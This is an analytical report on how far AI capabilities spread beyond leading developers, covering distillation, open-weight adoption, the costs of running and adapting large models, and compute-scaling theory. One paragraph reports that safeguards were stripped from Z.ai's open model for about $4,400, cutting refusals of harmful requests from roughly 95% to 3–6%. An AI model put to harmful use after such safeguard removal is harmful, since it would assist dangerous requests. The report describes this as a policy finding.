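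The review gives strong evidence that distillation has spread from universities into Chinese industry. But its examples mostly involve small models and modest amounts of data, so they do not show how much distillation contributed to the best Chinese models. In interviews with Reuters, an American official called industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

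### Whether the best Chinese models still depend on it

Several specialists think that distillation matters less than it used to. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that developers use a teacher's answers mainly to get a model started. Most of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts. Another model's attempts are a poor substitute because they don't reflect what the student would do. The hard parts are building varied tasks and reliable ways of checking the results, and each developer has to do both itself. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without any starting examples, and it worked, though it was less efficient and somewhat odd.

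Lambert agrees that distillation's share is shrinking as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning, and also says that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so a follower may not need the newest American one. Distillation still helps most when a developer moves into a subject where its model is weak, such as the advanced physics problems where American models are far ahead.

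Neither writer is neutral, since Beren works for Zyphra, a developer that distils, and Lambert has worked on open models that use the technique. But Toner, who wants stronger protection for American companies, also thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers are so close behind.

CNAS makes the best opposing case, which is that a small initial advantage may grow. A model that starts out better solves more of the problems it meets in reinforcement learning, so it can learn from harder ones, and the improved model can then produce data for the next model. Strong graders also matter more when tasks are long and complicated, because judging a rewritten program is much harder than checking a sum.

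CNAS also argues that competitive companies would be unlikely to invest so much in distillation if it were not worthwhile. That shows only that the benefit exceeds the cost, which may be low. At $15 per million tokens, everything MiniMax allegedly collected would cost $2–5 million. A company with a large training budget would pay that for a modest improvement.

Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to tell whether distillation contributed to a particular model. In July the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of using Claude Fable 5 to train K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence of this (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Fable 5 came out only weeks earlier, and Lambert thinks that was too late to have affected K3. A late round of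 fine-tuning on Fable 5's outputs is still conceivable, since Anthropic says that MiniMax once switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

The White House also accuses Moonshot AI of using banned Nvidia chips, which Nvidia's chief disputes, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House*. If the accusation is true, K3 is a poor example of what a developer can do with little compute, regardless of what it learned from Claude.

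A direct test of distillation would train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the data nor the original models, and that each full-sized run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller experiments are affordable, but their results may not hold for the largest models. Comparing benchmark scores does not help much either. Chinese models do relatively well at coding and badly at abstract puzzles, but this could be because coding is easier to distil or because Chinese companies care more about it.

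The steady lag also has more than one possible explanation. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, thinks in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that a repeated cycle of distilling and releasing models explains it better than independent invention does. Epoch AI tentatively attributes it to the gap in compute, which has also stayed about the same.

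The timing of China's progress gives some reason to doubt that distillation was its main cause. By SCSP's approximate reading of the ECI, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. Most of the narrowing came before the large distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026, and the gap had widened again by November 2025. This is not conclusive, because campaigns in 2023 and 2024 may have gone unnoticed.

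A better test would be a new capability that every leading company kept from the public. If followers matched it as quickly as they matched earlier ones, they could not have needed to train on the leaders' answers. GLM-5.3 comes close to such a test, because its hacking skills resemble those of the restricted Claude Mythos Preview. But GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at hacking, and the American agencies say that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

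The effect of American companies cutting off access would also be informative. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, by the investor Kevin Xu, predicts a temporary setback. Xu expects independent developers to suffer most, since large companies such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data, and expects a Chinese industry for expert-written data to grow to meet the demand. CNAS sees that industry's present weakness as a sign of dependence on distillation. Both could be right, in which case a cut-off would slow Chinese developers until the industry was built.

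### Catching up and overtaking

Distillation helps a follower catch up with a leader, but it becomes less useful as the follower gets closer, because a developer can copy only the answers that somebody else's model can already give. The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University made a similar point about their own work, warning that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

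Distillation also gives the leaders some control over the followers' pace. If a company uses a new model privately for four months before selling access, a follower that relies on the model's answers has to start four months later. Withholding a model costs the company sales, and Interconnects predicted in February that no leading company would risk giving up sales to outside developers. Two months later Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, which suggests that leaders will hold back at least some models for a while. Xu expects such restrictions to change little, since some Chinese companies do not need to distil.

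A student model can surpass its teacher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was for a time better than Anthropic's larger Opus model, and Lambert thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled it so well from versions of Opus. A student can also learn coding from one teacher and mathematics from another, then improve through reinforcement learning beyond what any of them taught it. But followers lack the full access that Anthropic had to its own models, and to surpass their teachers they have to rely on reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute, the resource they are short of.

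Epoch AI points out that catching up could still help a developer overtake the leaders. A developer that reaches their level with fewer resources can put what it saves into new ideas, one of which might be as important as reasoning models were. Epoch AI considers this unlikely with a tenth of the compute but does not rule it out.

Such a breakthrough could put a follower in front, but probably not for long. Richer companies would try to reproduce the method, and the spread of reasoning models suggests they would need months at most. They could then apply it with ten times the follower's compute. If the follower had published the weights, as most Chinese developers do, the richer companies could also study the model itself and train on its answers. To stay in front, the follower would have to keep the method secret long enough to turn its lead into more compute, through sales, investment or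 government support, and by then it would be one of the few rich developers itself.

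## Whether open weights create new developers or only new users

Most of the strongest developers behind the leaders publish their models' weights, but not the data, experiments and compute needed to train a successor. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) similarly argues that a country that can cheaply run somebody else's model has not gained the ability to train its own. Millions of downloads could therefore refute the claim that AI capabilities would stay contained without being evidence against the claim that only a few projects would build advanced AI.

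### Who uses open models

In April 2026 two US House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese open models. The Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the findings in November. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes the contents of the documents and briefings the chairs obtained from three companies.

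Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food-delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but replacing one that was embedded in a larger system might take six months. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own-brand model Composer 2 on a model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

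The chairs, who want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, chose the companies. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) quotes the report's description of the cases as "illustrative, not exhaustive". The companies' own answers are good evidence that large businesses rely on these models, but three companies are too few to show how common this is.

Broader figures depend heavily on whose use they cover. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) covers business customers of the data company Databricks. *Global Enterprise AI Spending Reaches $176.8 Billion* (Yue, 2026), in China's National Business Daily, reports a survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies. *State of AI* (2026) and *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026) use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where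 software developers can reach many companies' models through one account.

| Source | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blake | Open models' share of tokens, Databricks customers | 7.3% in July 2026, 30.9% in November |
| Yue | Open models' share of tokens, American companies | 11% in September 2025, 19% a year later |
| Yue | Open models' share of spending on models, American companies | 6% in September 2025, 4% a year later |
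| *State of AI* | Open models' share of tokens, OpenRouter | About a third in late 2025 |
| Yicai Global | Chinese models' share of tokens, OpenRouter | 53% in the week to 22 November 2026 |

OpenRouter gives the highest figures and is the least typical source. Epoch AI points out that most people who use Claude, for example, don't reach it through OpenRouter. Developers can also raise their rankings by giving their models away. AI Proem, in *Part II*, heard that Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot AI each offered a model free for a week through the coding tool Kilo Code, and that people in the industry consider the rankings inflated. The national totals also have gaps. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports that in one October week, Chinese models processed 87 trillion of 172 trillion tokens and American models processed 19 trillion. The other 66 trillion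 aren't assigned to either country, so the national totals probably include only the models near the top of the ranking.

The survey comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, which sells closed models. Its report, *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, appears under a banner congratulating Anthropic on its sale of shares. Still, the survey's numbers are consistent with each other. Open models cost these companies an average of $0.13 per million tokens, and closed models cost $0.70. If open models handle 19% of the tokens at those prices, they should account for about 4% of spending, which is the share the survey found.

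Open models therefore probably handle between a fifth and a third of the tokens at American companies like these, and the share is rising. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 69% of companies' spending on using AI in 2026, up from 50% a year earlier. This matters for new developers because that spending helps pay for the next generation of models.

Download counts are harder to interpret, because a company can download a model once and use it to serve millions of customers, while a student may download ten and use none. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report says that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses cumulative downloads from Hugging Face as its main measure of adoption. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) improves on the public counts by removing duplicates, but the corrected counts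 still don't show how much each model is used.

### Running and changing a very large model

Kimi K3 is free to download but not to run. It has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes if they are compressed to 4 bits each, as is common. K3 uses only a small share of them for any one token, but the next token may use different ones, so all of them have to stay in fast memory. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone take up 18 chips. Servers usually hold eight chips, so three servers would fit the weights and leave some room for the text the model is working on. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $420,000 a year. Many companies can afford this, though a popular service would need many such sets of servers. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are required.

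Training a model takes more memory than running it. The usual method stores each weight, the latest correction to it and a record of earlier corrections, which together take about 16 bytes per weight. For K3 that comes to 45 terabytes, which requires at least 560 H100s. Renting them costs roughly $190,000 a week. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, often less than 1% of the total. A company could probably adapt K3 this way with four or five servers.

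The House report estimates that stripping most of the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model cost $4,400, as Bot Mutiny recounts. The model refused about 95% of harmful requests before the change and 3–6% afterwards. Someone making such a change doesn't have to teach the model anything new, because the dangerous knowledge is already in the weights.

Teaching a model new skills through post-training takes more work, and few companies try. Guancha's *89% of American Companies' Open-Model Bills Go to Chinese AI* (2026) reports from the Menlo survey that 10% of those developing with AI did any post-training in 2026, up from 6% the year before, and that 91% of that group relied on outside partners. Most companies instead swap one supplier's model for another's. Lindy and Coinbase both saved money this way, but neither came closer to building a model. Ifeng's *89% of US Companies' Open-Source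 AI Spending Flows to Chinese Models* (2026) reports that Lindy, a start-up with 25 employees, was spending more on AI than on its payroll. In June it replaced Claude with DeepSeek V4 as its default model and cut its costs by about 95%. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default for its engineers and nearly halved its AI bill, even though its token use kept growing.

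Cursor has gone furthest without a base model of its own. According to Lee Robinson, who works there, only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into Moonshot AI's base model, and the rest went into Cursor's own training. If so, Cursor did a large part of a developer's work. But it had the unusual advantage of being able to train on the kind of coding tasks its many users bring to it. Composer 2 is also specialized for programming, and Cursor still depended on another developer for the general ability it started from.

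Cursor's success may not add an independent builder either. SpaceX, which already owns one of the five developers with the most compute, is buying Cursor for $60 billion, according to Slashdot. Open weights let Cursor start training models, and SpaceX's chips may let it train one from scratch.

### Counting the builders

According to Gomes, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Users increasingly upload altered versions of existing models, so the total is a poor measure of how many organisations can train a strong model from scratch, and it doesn't refute the entry claim by itself.

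A better test is who made the best open model at each date. No single ranking covers the whole period, so the list below includes models that led, or nearly led, the main comparisons of their time.

| Date | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta |
| September 2023 | Falcon 180B | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi |
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral AI, France |
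| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B | Meta |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B, updated version | Alibaba |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | Z.ai |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI |

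Seven organisations appear in a little over three years, but only four, all Chinese, appear since the start of 2025. The best open models come from a handful of developers, as do the best closed ones. The two groups barely overlap, so there are more leading developers in total than either side of the dispute usually assumes.

A larger group of developers is just behind these four. In the October week that Chu describes, the five most-used models on OpenRouter came from five Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, StepFun and Tencent. Usage also shifts quickly between developers. According to Tunguz, a technology investor, MiniMax and Moonshot AI took over DeepSeek's early lead among open models in late 2025, and then new releases from Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek itself changed the order again. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that Baidu, which had kept its models closed,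 has also begun publishing weights.

America also has new entrants. Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in 2025, released its 975-billion-parameter model Inkling on 15 July 2026. According to Tunguz (2026), Inkling handles images as well as text, and its licence lets anyone use it commercially. It is the best example of open weights helping to create a developer, since Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 in its early fine-tuning. Open models are particularly useful for training other models because anyone with the weights can see the full probabilities behind each word. But Thinking Machines had also raised about $2 billion, far more than an ordinary start-up.

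Arcee, a much smaller American company, is a better counterexample to the entry claim. It says it spent about $20 million in total on a family of models that includes the 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large, released in January 2026. Hundreds of organisations could afford that. But Trinity Large was well behind the most capable models, and Arcee has not led even among open ones. The House report found that the best American open model ranked tenth in the latest independent comparison it used, behind six Chinese ones.

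Together with the four recent leaders, these companies make roughly a dozen that train their own large open models, though several reportedly wait for DeepSeek's designs before they start. Some, such as Amazon, Tencent and Alibaba, are very rich, and most of the others have raised large sums. Open weights have made it cheaper to become a follower by supplying a starting point, a teacher model and a published design, but they haven't yet enabled anyone to overtake the leaders. Tunguz, who is enthusiastic about open models, says these models have never taken a clear lead. On this evidence, the entry claim is weaker for companies a few months behind the leaders but mostly intact for the leading edge.

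### Pooling computers

People who can't afford a data centre might combine the computers they have. But the chips have to share their corrections to the weights repeatedly during training, and an ordinary internet connection is far slower than the cables inside a data centre. Developers reduce this communication by letting each site train alone for many steps before it sends the others a compressed summary of what changed.

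In late 2024, the American start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. In early 2026, a group called Covenant AI finished Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 6 × 10^22 FLOP for INTELLECT-1 and about 5 × 10^23 for Covenant-72B.

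An eightfold increase in less than a year and a half is impressive, but the largest runs of 2025 probably used more than 10^26 FLOP, at least 200 times as much as Covenant-72B, and DeepSeek used about eight times as much as Covenant-72B for R1. The participants also used the same kinds of chips as data centres, not home computers. Pooling has let scattered owners of good chips train a moderately large model together. That might matter a great deal if governments tried to limit training by watching large data centres, but so far it has not produced a developer near the leading edge.

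### Pooling models

Another proposal is to combine finished models instead of training a bigger one. Trask, who works on privacy technology, argues in *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again* that networks of smaller models now beat any single model on accuracy, speed and cost. Trask cites tests in which pairs of models together matched or beat Claude Fable 5 for about half the price. In an earlier experiment by Trask, a weighted combination of models scored in the low 50s on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam.

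Combining several models' answers by majority vote can improve accuracy. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three are right 34% of the time and exactly two are right 44% of the time, so a majority vote is right 78% of the time. If the models always make the same mistakes, accuracy stays at 70%. Real models fall in between, and those trained on similar data or on one another's answers probably share many mistakes.

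Trask's conclusion goes much too far. Most of the models in the winning combinations were closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Trask acknowledges, so the combinations depended on the companies they were supposed to have overtaken. Those companies can also combine models, including unreleased ones. If pairing a model with itself helps, as Trask reports for Claude Opus, a fair test would compare a combination of weaker models with a combination of Fables. A commenter on the essay adds that the leading companies could forbid customers to combine their models with others.

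Voting also helps little with long tasks that none of the models can do. K3 never got full control of the target in the UK and US governments' 41 browser attacks. If several models all fail in this way, there is no correct answer to vote for. Dividing a long task among models with different strengths might work better, but the examples in the essay are mostly about accuracy on tests. They support the narrower claim that a clever buyer can get near-leading performance for less money, which helps users but creates no new source of models.

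### Why companies give weights away

The supply of strong open models depends on a few companies continuing to publish models that are expensive to make. Their reasons are partly commercial. According to AI Proem, Chinese customers expect software to be nearly free because the largest technology companies give it away to attract users. A smaller developer that could not charge much for its model at home loses less by publishing it. Publishing also saves the developer's scarce chips, because outside companies that download the weights run the model on their own.

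Developers can also make some money from open weights. AI Proem heard an unconfirmed claim that cloud companies such as Tencent pay DeepSeek sums on the order of 1 billion yuan to get its designs and weights before release, so they can prepare their systems. Z.ai reportedly hopes that governments unwilling to depend entirely on America will leave 20–30% of the market open to Chinese suppliers. Those governments can run an open-weight model on their own machines, which makes it easier to sell to them.

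The Chinese state has its own reasons to support open models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, China's cabinet has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funds and cheap compute help the leading developers bear heavy losses. *Two Loops*, from the USCC, an advisory body to Congress, suggests that cheap open models spread through China's factories and logistics networks, where they generate real-world data that developers can use to improve the next models. Both American bodies see China as a rival and may overstate how strategic these releases are, but the releases could have both commercial and strategic motives.

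None of these reasons is very secure. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing, and a developer can't finance its next model with downloads. Licences are getting stricter, and some now require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. Epoch AI saw signs in April that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases, although Tunguz still expected its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8 to be open in July. Meta, whose chief executive called open source "the path forward" in 2024, has since turned towards closed models while promising to open some versions eventually. Baidu turned towards open models after DeepSeek's success. Companies can therefore change course in either direction within a year or two.

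Beijing could also decide for them. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would restrict the deployment of some models abroad but not foreigners' access to them through websites and apps. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it offers simpler licensing for other open-source exports. The rules as drafted would not stop exports of open models, but they could give officials a say over models whose weights are not yet public. Officials could also tighten an existing licensing requirement more easily than they could introduce a new one.

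Even if every developer stopped releasing open weights, the models already released could not be recalled. According to IANS, a Chinese military project calls for running four domestic companies' models on an offline network, and anyone else can keep a copy of K3 and run it offline too. A halt would affect only later capabilities, and it would work only if it included every developer close to the leaders. If all the Chinese companies stopped publishing weights but Amazon did not, Raschka's December figures imply that the best open model would be about 177 days behind the leaders instead of 93. Outsiders would get each new capability roughly three months later, but they could still keep it permanently.

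## Whether the gap shrinks or lasts as compute grows

People who think AI capabilities have spread and people who think only a few developers can afford the most advanced AI often cite the same improvements in chips and methods. These improvements make every existing capability cheaper to reproduce, and they also let the richest developers build something new. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates these two effects. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5, so far more people could do it. But a developer that still had $1,000 to spend in 2021 could train a better program, and one with $1 million could train an even better one. In the paper's model, the biggest spenders keep reaching new capabilities first, while older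 capabilities spread.

Pilz and colleagues noted an exception for tasks where performance reaches a ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so extra money bought the leaders almost nothing and everyone else could catch up. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), part of a group at MIT, developed a mathematical theory of such ceilings in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* and argued that developers with small budgets would eventually come close to the best models. A sequel from the same group, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), showed that whether they do depends on how one measures capability. If so, both sides of the dispute can be right about different uses of AI.

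### Two developers, one of them with a fixed budget

The model compares two developers that start with the same training budget. One, whose models the MIT group calls "meek", spends the same amount every year. The other, the leader, multiplies its spending every year. Both benefit from better chips and better methods.

The 2025 paper mainly compares their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. Loss falls as compute grows, but more and more slowly, towards a floor that exists because text is partly unpredictable. After *t* years, the gap between the two developers is

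ΔL = A[(g_h g_a)^t C₀]^(−α) − A[(g_h g_a g_i)^t C₀]^(−α)

The first term is the fixed-budget developer's loss above the floor, and the second is the leader's. The quantities in square brackets are effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data. These improvements let the same number of operations achieve a lower loss.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the 2025 paper |
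|---|---|---|
| t | Years since the two budgets were equal | |
| C₀ | Compute that the starting budget buys | 10^20 FLOP, for $1,000 |
| g_h | Yearly gain from better hardware, for both developers | 1.4 times |
| g_a | Yearly gain from better algorithms and data, for both developers | 2.8 times |
| g_i | Yearly growth in the leader's spending | 3.57 times |
| α | How steeply loss falls as compute grows | 0.155 |
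| A | A constant that sets the scale of the loss | 1,070 |

The gap starts at zero, widens as the leader pulls ahead, and then narrows because both developers are approaching the same floor. It is widest after ln[ln(g_h g_a g_i) / ln(g_h g_a)] / (α ln g_i) years, or 3.3 years with these values. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that $1,000 was a leading budget in 2017, so a developer that never spent more would have been at its greatest disadvantage around 2020. With an older estimate of α, 0.057, the gap is widest after about ten years.

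As an illustration with rounder numbers, suppose that shared progress multiplies effective compute by 4 every year (g_h × g_a), the leader's spending triples every year, α is 0.154, and both developers start with a loss of 1 above the floor. The table also compares the length of task that each developer's models can finish. It treats task length as inversely proportional to loss because, if a long task is a chain of small steps, halving the error rate per step lets a model finish a chain about twice as long.

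| Years | Leader's spending, relative to the other developer's | Fixed-budget developer's loss | Leader's loss | Gap in loss | Leader's task length, relative to the other developer's | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 1.2 times | 5 months |
| 3 | 27 times | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| 10 | 59,000 times | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5.4 times | 53 months |

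After ten years the leader spends 59,000 times as much as the fixed-budget developer, yet its advantage in loss is smaller than it was after one year. Over the same period its advantage in task length grows from 1.2 times to 5.4 times. The fixed-budget developer also falls about five months further behind each year, because it progresses only 56% as fast as the leader.

For years, the best open models have stayed within months of the leading models, so their developers do not behave like the fixed-budget developer in this model. Their spending has grown too, or they have found other ways to save compute. The fixed-budget model fits a university or a small company better than it fits Moonshot AI.

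### Measures with and without a ceiling

Fogelson and colleagues extended the argument from loss to any measure of performance P(C) that changes smoothly with effective compute C and never falls as C grows. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor *b* each year and the other developer's by a smaller factor *a*, where *a* is above 1. The gap eventually closes if P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀) tends to zero as *t* grows, for every such pair of factors and every starting level of compute C₀.

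If the measure has an upper limit, as a test score does at 100%, the gap always closes. Both developers approach the same limit, and the slower one eventually gets arbitrarily close to it, however much faster the leader got there.

If the measure P has no upper limit, the gap closes only if P grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, so that P(C) / log log C tends to zero as C grows. This result assumes that the slope of P against log log C eventually only rises or only falls, which excludes measures that keep speeding up and slowing down forever.

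The double logarithm appears because compute grows exponentially. The logarithm of the leader's compute is t log b + log C₀, and the other developer's is t log a + log C₀. After many years, the first is a nearly constant multiple of the second, 1.79 times in the illustration. Taking logarithms again turns that multiple into a nearly constant difference, here 0.58. The gap settles at a fixed size on a measure that grows exactly like log log C, closes on one that grows more slowly, and widens on one that grows faster.

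Hardly any unbounded measure that people use grows slowly enough for the gap to close. Raising compute from 10^26 to 10^52 FLOP, which is far beyond anything now imaginable, adds only 0.69 to log log C. By contrast, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by about the same amount each time compute doubles, using the method developed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). On such a score, the leader's advantage over a fixed-budget developer would grow by the same amount every year for as long as the leader kept raising its spending at the same rate.

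The same skill can often be measured on a bounded scale, such as accuracy, or an unbounded one, such as the length of task a model can finish. Suppose a leader's model gets 1% of steps wrong and a follower's gets 2% wrong. The leader's model can finish a 69-step task half the time, while the follower's can finish a 34-step task half the time. Some years later, the error rates are 0.1% and 0.5%. The difference in accuracy has shrunk from 1 percentage point to 0.4, but the task length each model can finish half the time is now 693 steps for the leader's and 138 for the follower's.

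Which measure matters depends on what someone wants from the model. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers. One checks the model's code every few hours and wants it to be correct each time. Once cheap models are nearly always right over a few hours, this engineer has little reason to pay for a better one. The other wants to hand over the longest project possible, and will keep noticing the difference between cheap models and better ones.

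Fogelson and colleagues also projected both kinds of measure from a real trend. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the length of task leading models can finish half the time was doubling about every seven months. Under the projection's assumptions, task length would double about every 13 months for a developer whose budget stayed at GPT-4's level. The leader's tasks would be about 13 times as long as this developer's at the start of 2028 and over 200 times as long by early 2033. On tasks that take a person four hours, however, the leader's advantage in success rate would peak at 47 percentage points around the start of 2028 and fall to 8 points by early 2033. Fogelson and colleagues call these results stylised estimates, not forecasts, but they show how far the two measures can diverge even when they come from the same trend. The illustration above is conservative, because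 real task lengths have grown much faster than the 47% a year it assumes for the leader.

This has already happened in chess. Chess programs have kept getting stronger with more compute, and they may continue to for a very long time. But a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so people who only want to beat other people need nothing stronger. On one common scale, a player twice as strong as an opponent wins two games out of three, ignoring draws. Suppose a phone were a thousand times as strong as the champion and a supercomputer a million times as strong. The phone would win 99.9% of its games against the champion and the supercomputer would win 99.9999%, which is almost the same. But the supercomputer would win 99.9% of its games against the phone.

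Measures of harm can mislead in the same way. A test might show that the percentage of cases in which a model misbehaves, a bounded measure, is falling. But if that rate halved every year while the damage per case tripled, because more capable models can do more damage, the expected harm would still grow by half every year.

### What compute has bought so far

The theory says what would happen in the long run if compute drove performance. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much it has done so. They collected 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, leaving out reasoning models, and compared the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated training compute with the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token. Then they fitted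 an equation:

log-odds of a right answer = constant + β × log(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures methods that spread through the whole field. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", is whatever lets one company consistently get more from the same compute than others. The remainder covers everything specific to a single model.

Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of a right answer by 0.79, which slightly more than doubles the odds. By the end of the period, shared progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Individual developers' "secret sauce" also made a large difference, and the most efficient developers needed about one-sixtieth as much compute as small developers to reach the same score. Even within one company, the efficiency of models varied about 40-fold.

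Among the top models, however, compute outweighed everything else. The best score rose from 30% with Meta's Llama 2 70B to 85% with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues estimate that extra compute alone would have added 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7 and secret sauce 0.3, while GPT-4.5 lost 1.3 because it was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards. They conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the leading edge.

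This percentage is probably too high. OpenAI has not said how much compute it used for GPT-4.5, so Mertens and colleagues used a website's guess of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Experts think the largest runs of 2025 passed 10^26 FLOP, about a fortieth of that guess. When Mertens and colleagues left out the website's guesses, compute remained the main cause of progress. But the best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, and they put its compute at 6 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently by counting all 671 billion of its parameters. V3 uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighteenth as much. With that figure and the same value of β, compute accounts for roughly a quarter of the rise from Llama 2 to V3, instead of about four-fifths. This correction is rough, because correcting all the similar models would also change β. Even so, efficient methods seem to have contributed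 more to V3 than the study suggests.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that leading models' scores on the science test GPQA Diamond clearly rose with compute, but found no such pattern on two mathematics tests. Mertens and colleagues found that compute was the main cause of progress on one of those tests, MATH Level 5, but they studied many more models, most of them weaker. Compute has clearly helped the leaders, but these data don't show by how much.

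There is strong evidence that training a model to lower levels of capability now takes less compute. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after a correction for guessing, fell 50-fold in about two years. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. These falls are partly due to help from larger models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the model at the end of the 50-fold fall, by cutting down one of its larger models and distilling the original into the smaller version. The study's figure for Minitron is too small to include the compute used to train the larger model. A developer would therefore need more compute than that figure unless it could download a strong open model to start from.

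Gundlach and colleagues used scores published by Artificial Analysis to examine whether gaps were closing. Models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens were quickly catching up with the best models at any price. But when they compared models of a fixed size, a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, the gap stayed the same or grew, though they called this result inconclusive.

Their theory predicts that users will catch up sooner than developers. If the cost of running a model falls tenfold, a user can run one ten times as large for the same money. Training that larger model efficiently takes about 100 times the compute, because it also needs more data, but somebody else has already paid for the training. A developer with a fixed training budget has to wait until that budget covers 100 times the compute.

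### Whether everyone shares in progress

The model assumes that new methods help small training runs as much as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT (2025), gives reasons to doubt this. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained small models with and without the main inventions of those years. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for inventions they had not tested, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

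Much of the rest probably came from inventions that save more as compute grows. The most important was the Transformer. It needed about an eighth of the compute of the older LSTM design to reach one level of loss, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. For a very small training run, better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from better chips. But the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the conclusions about large models require extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude.

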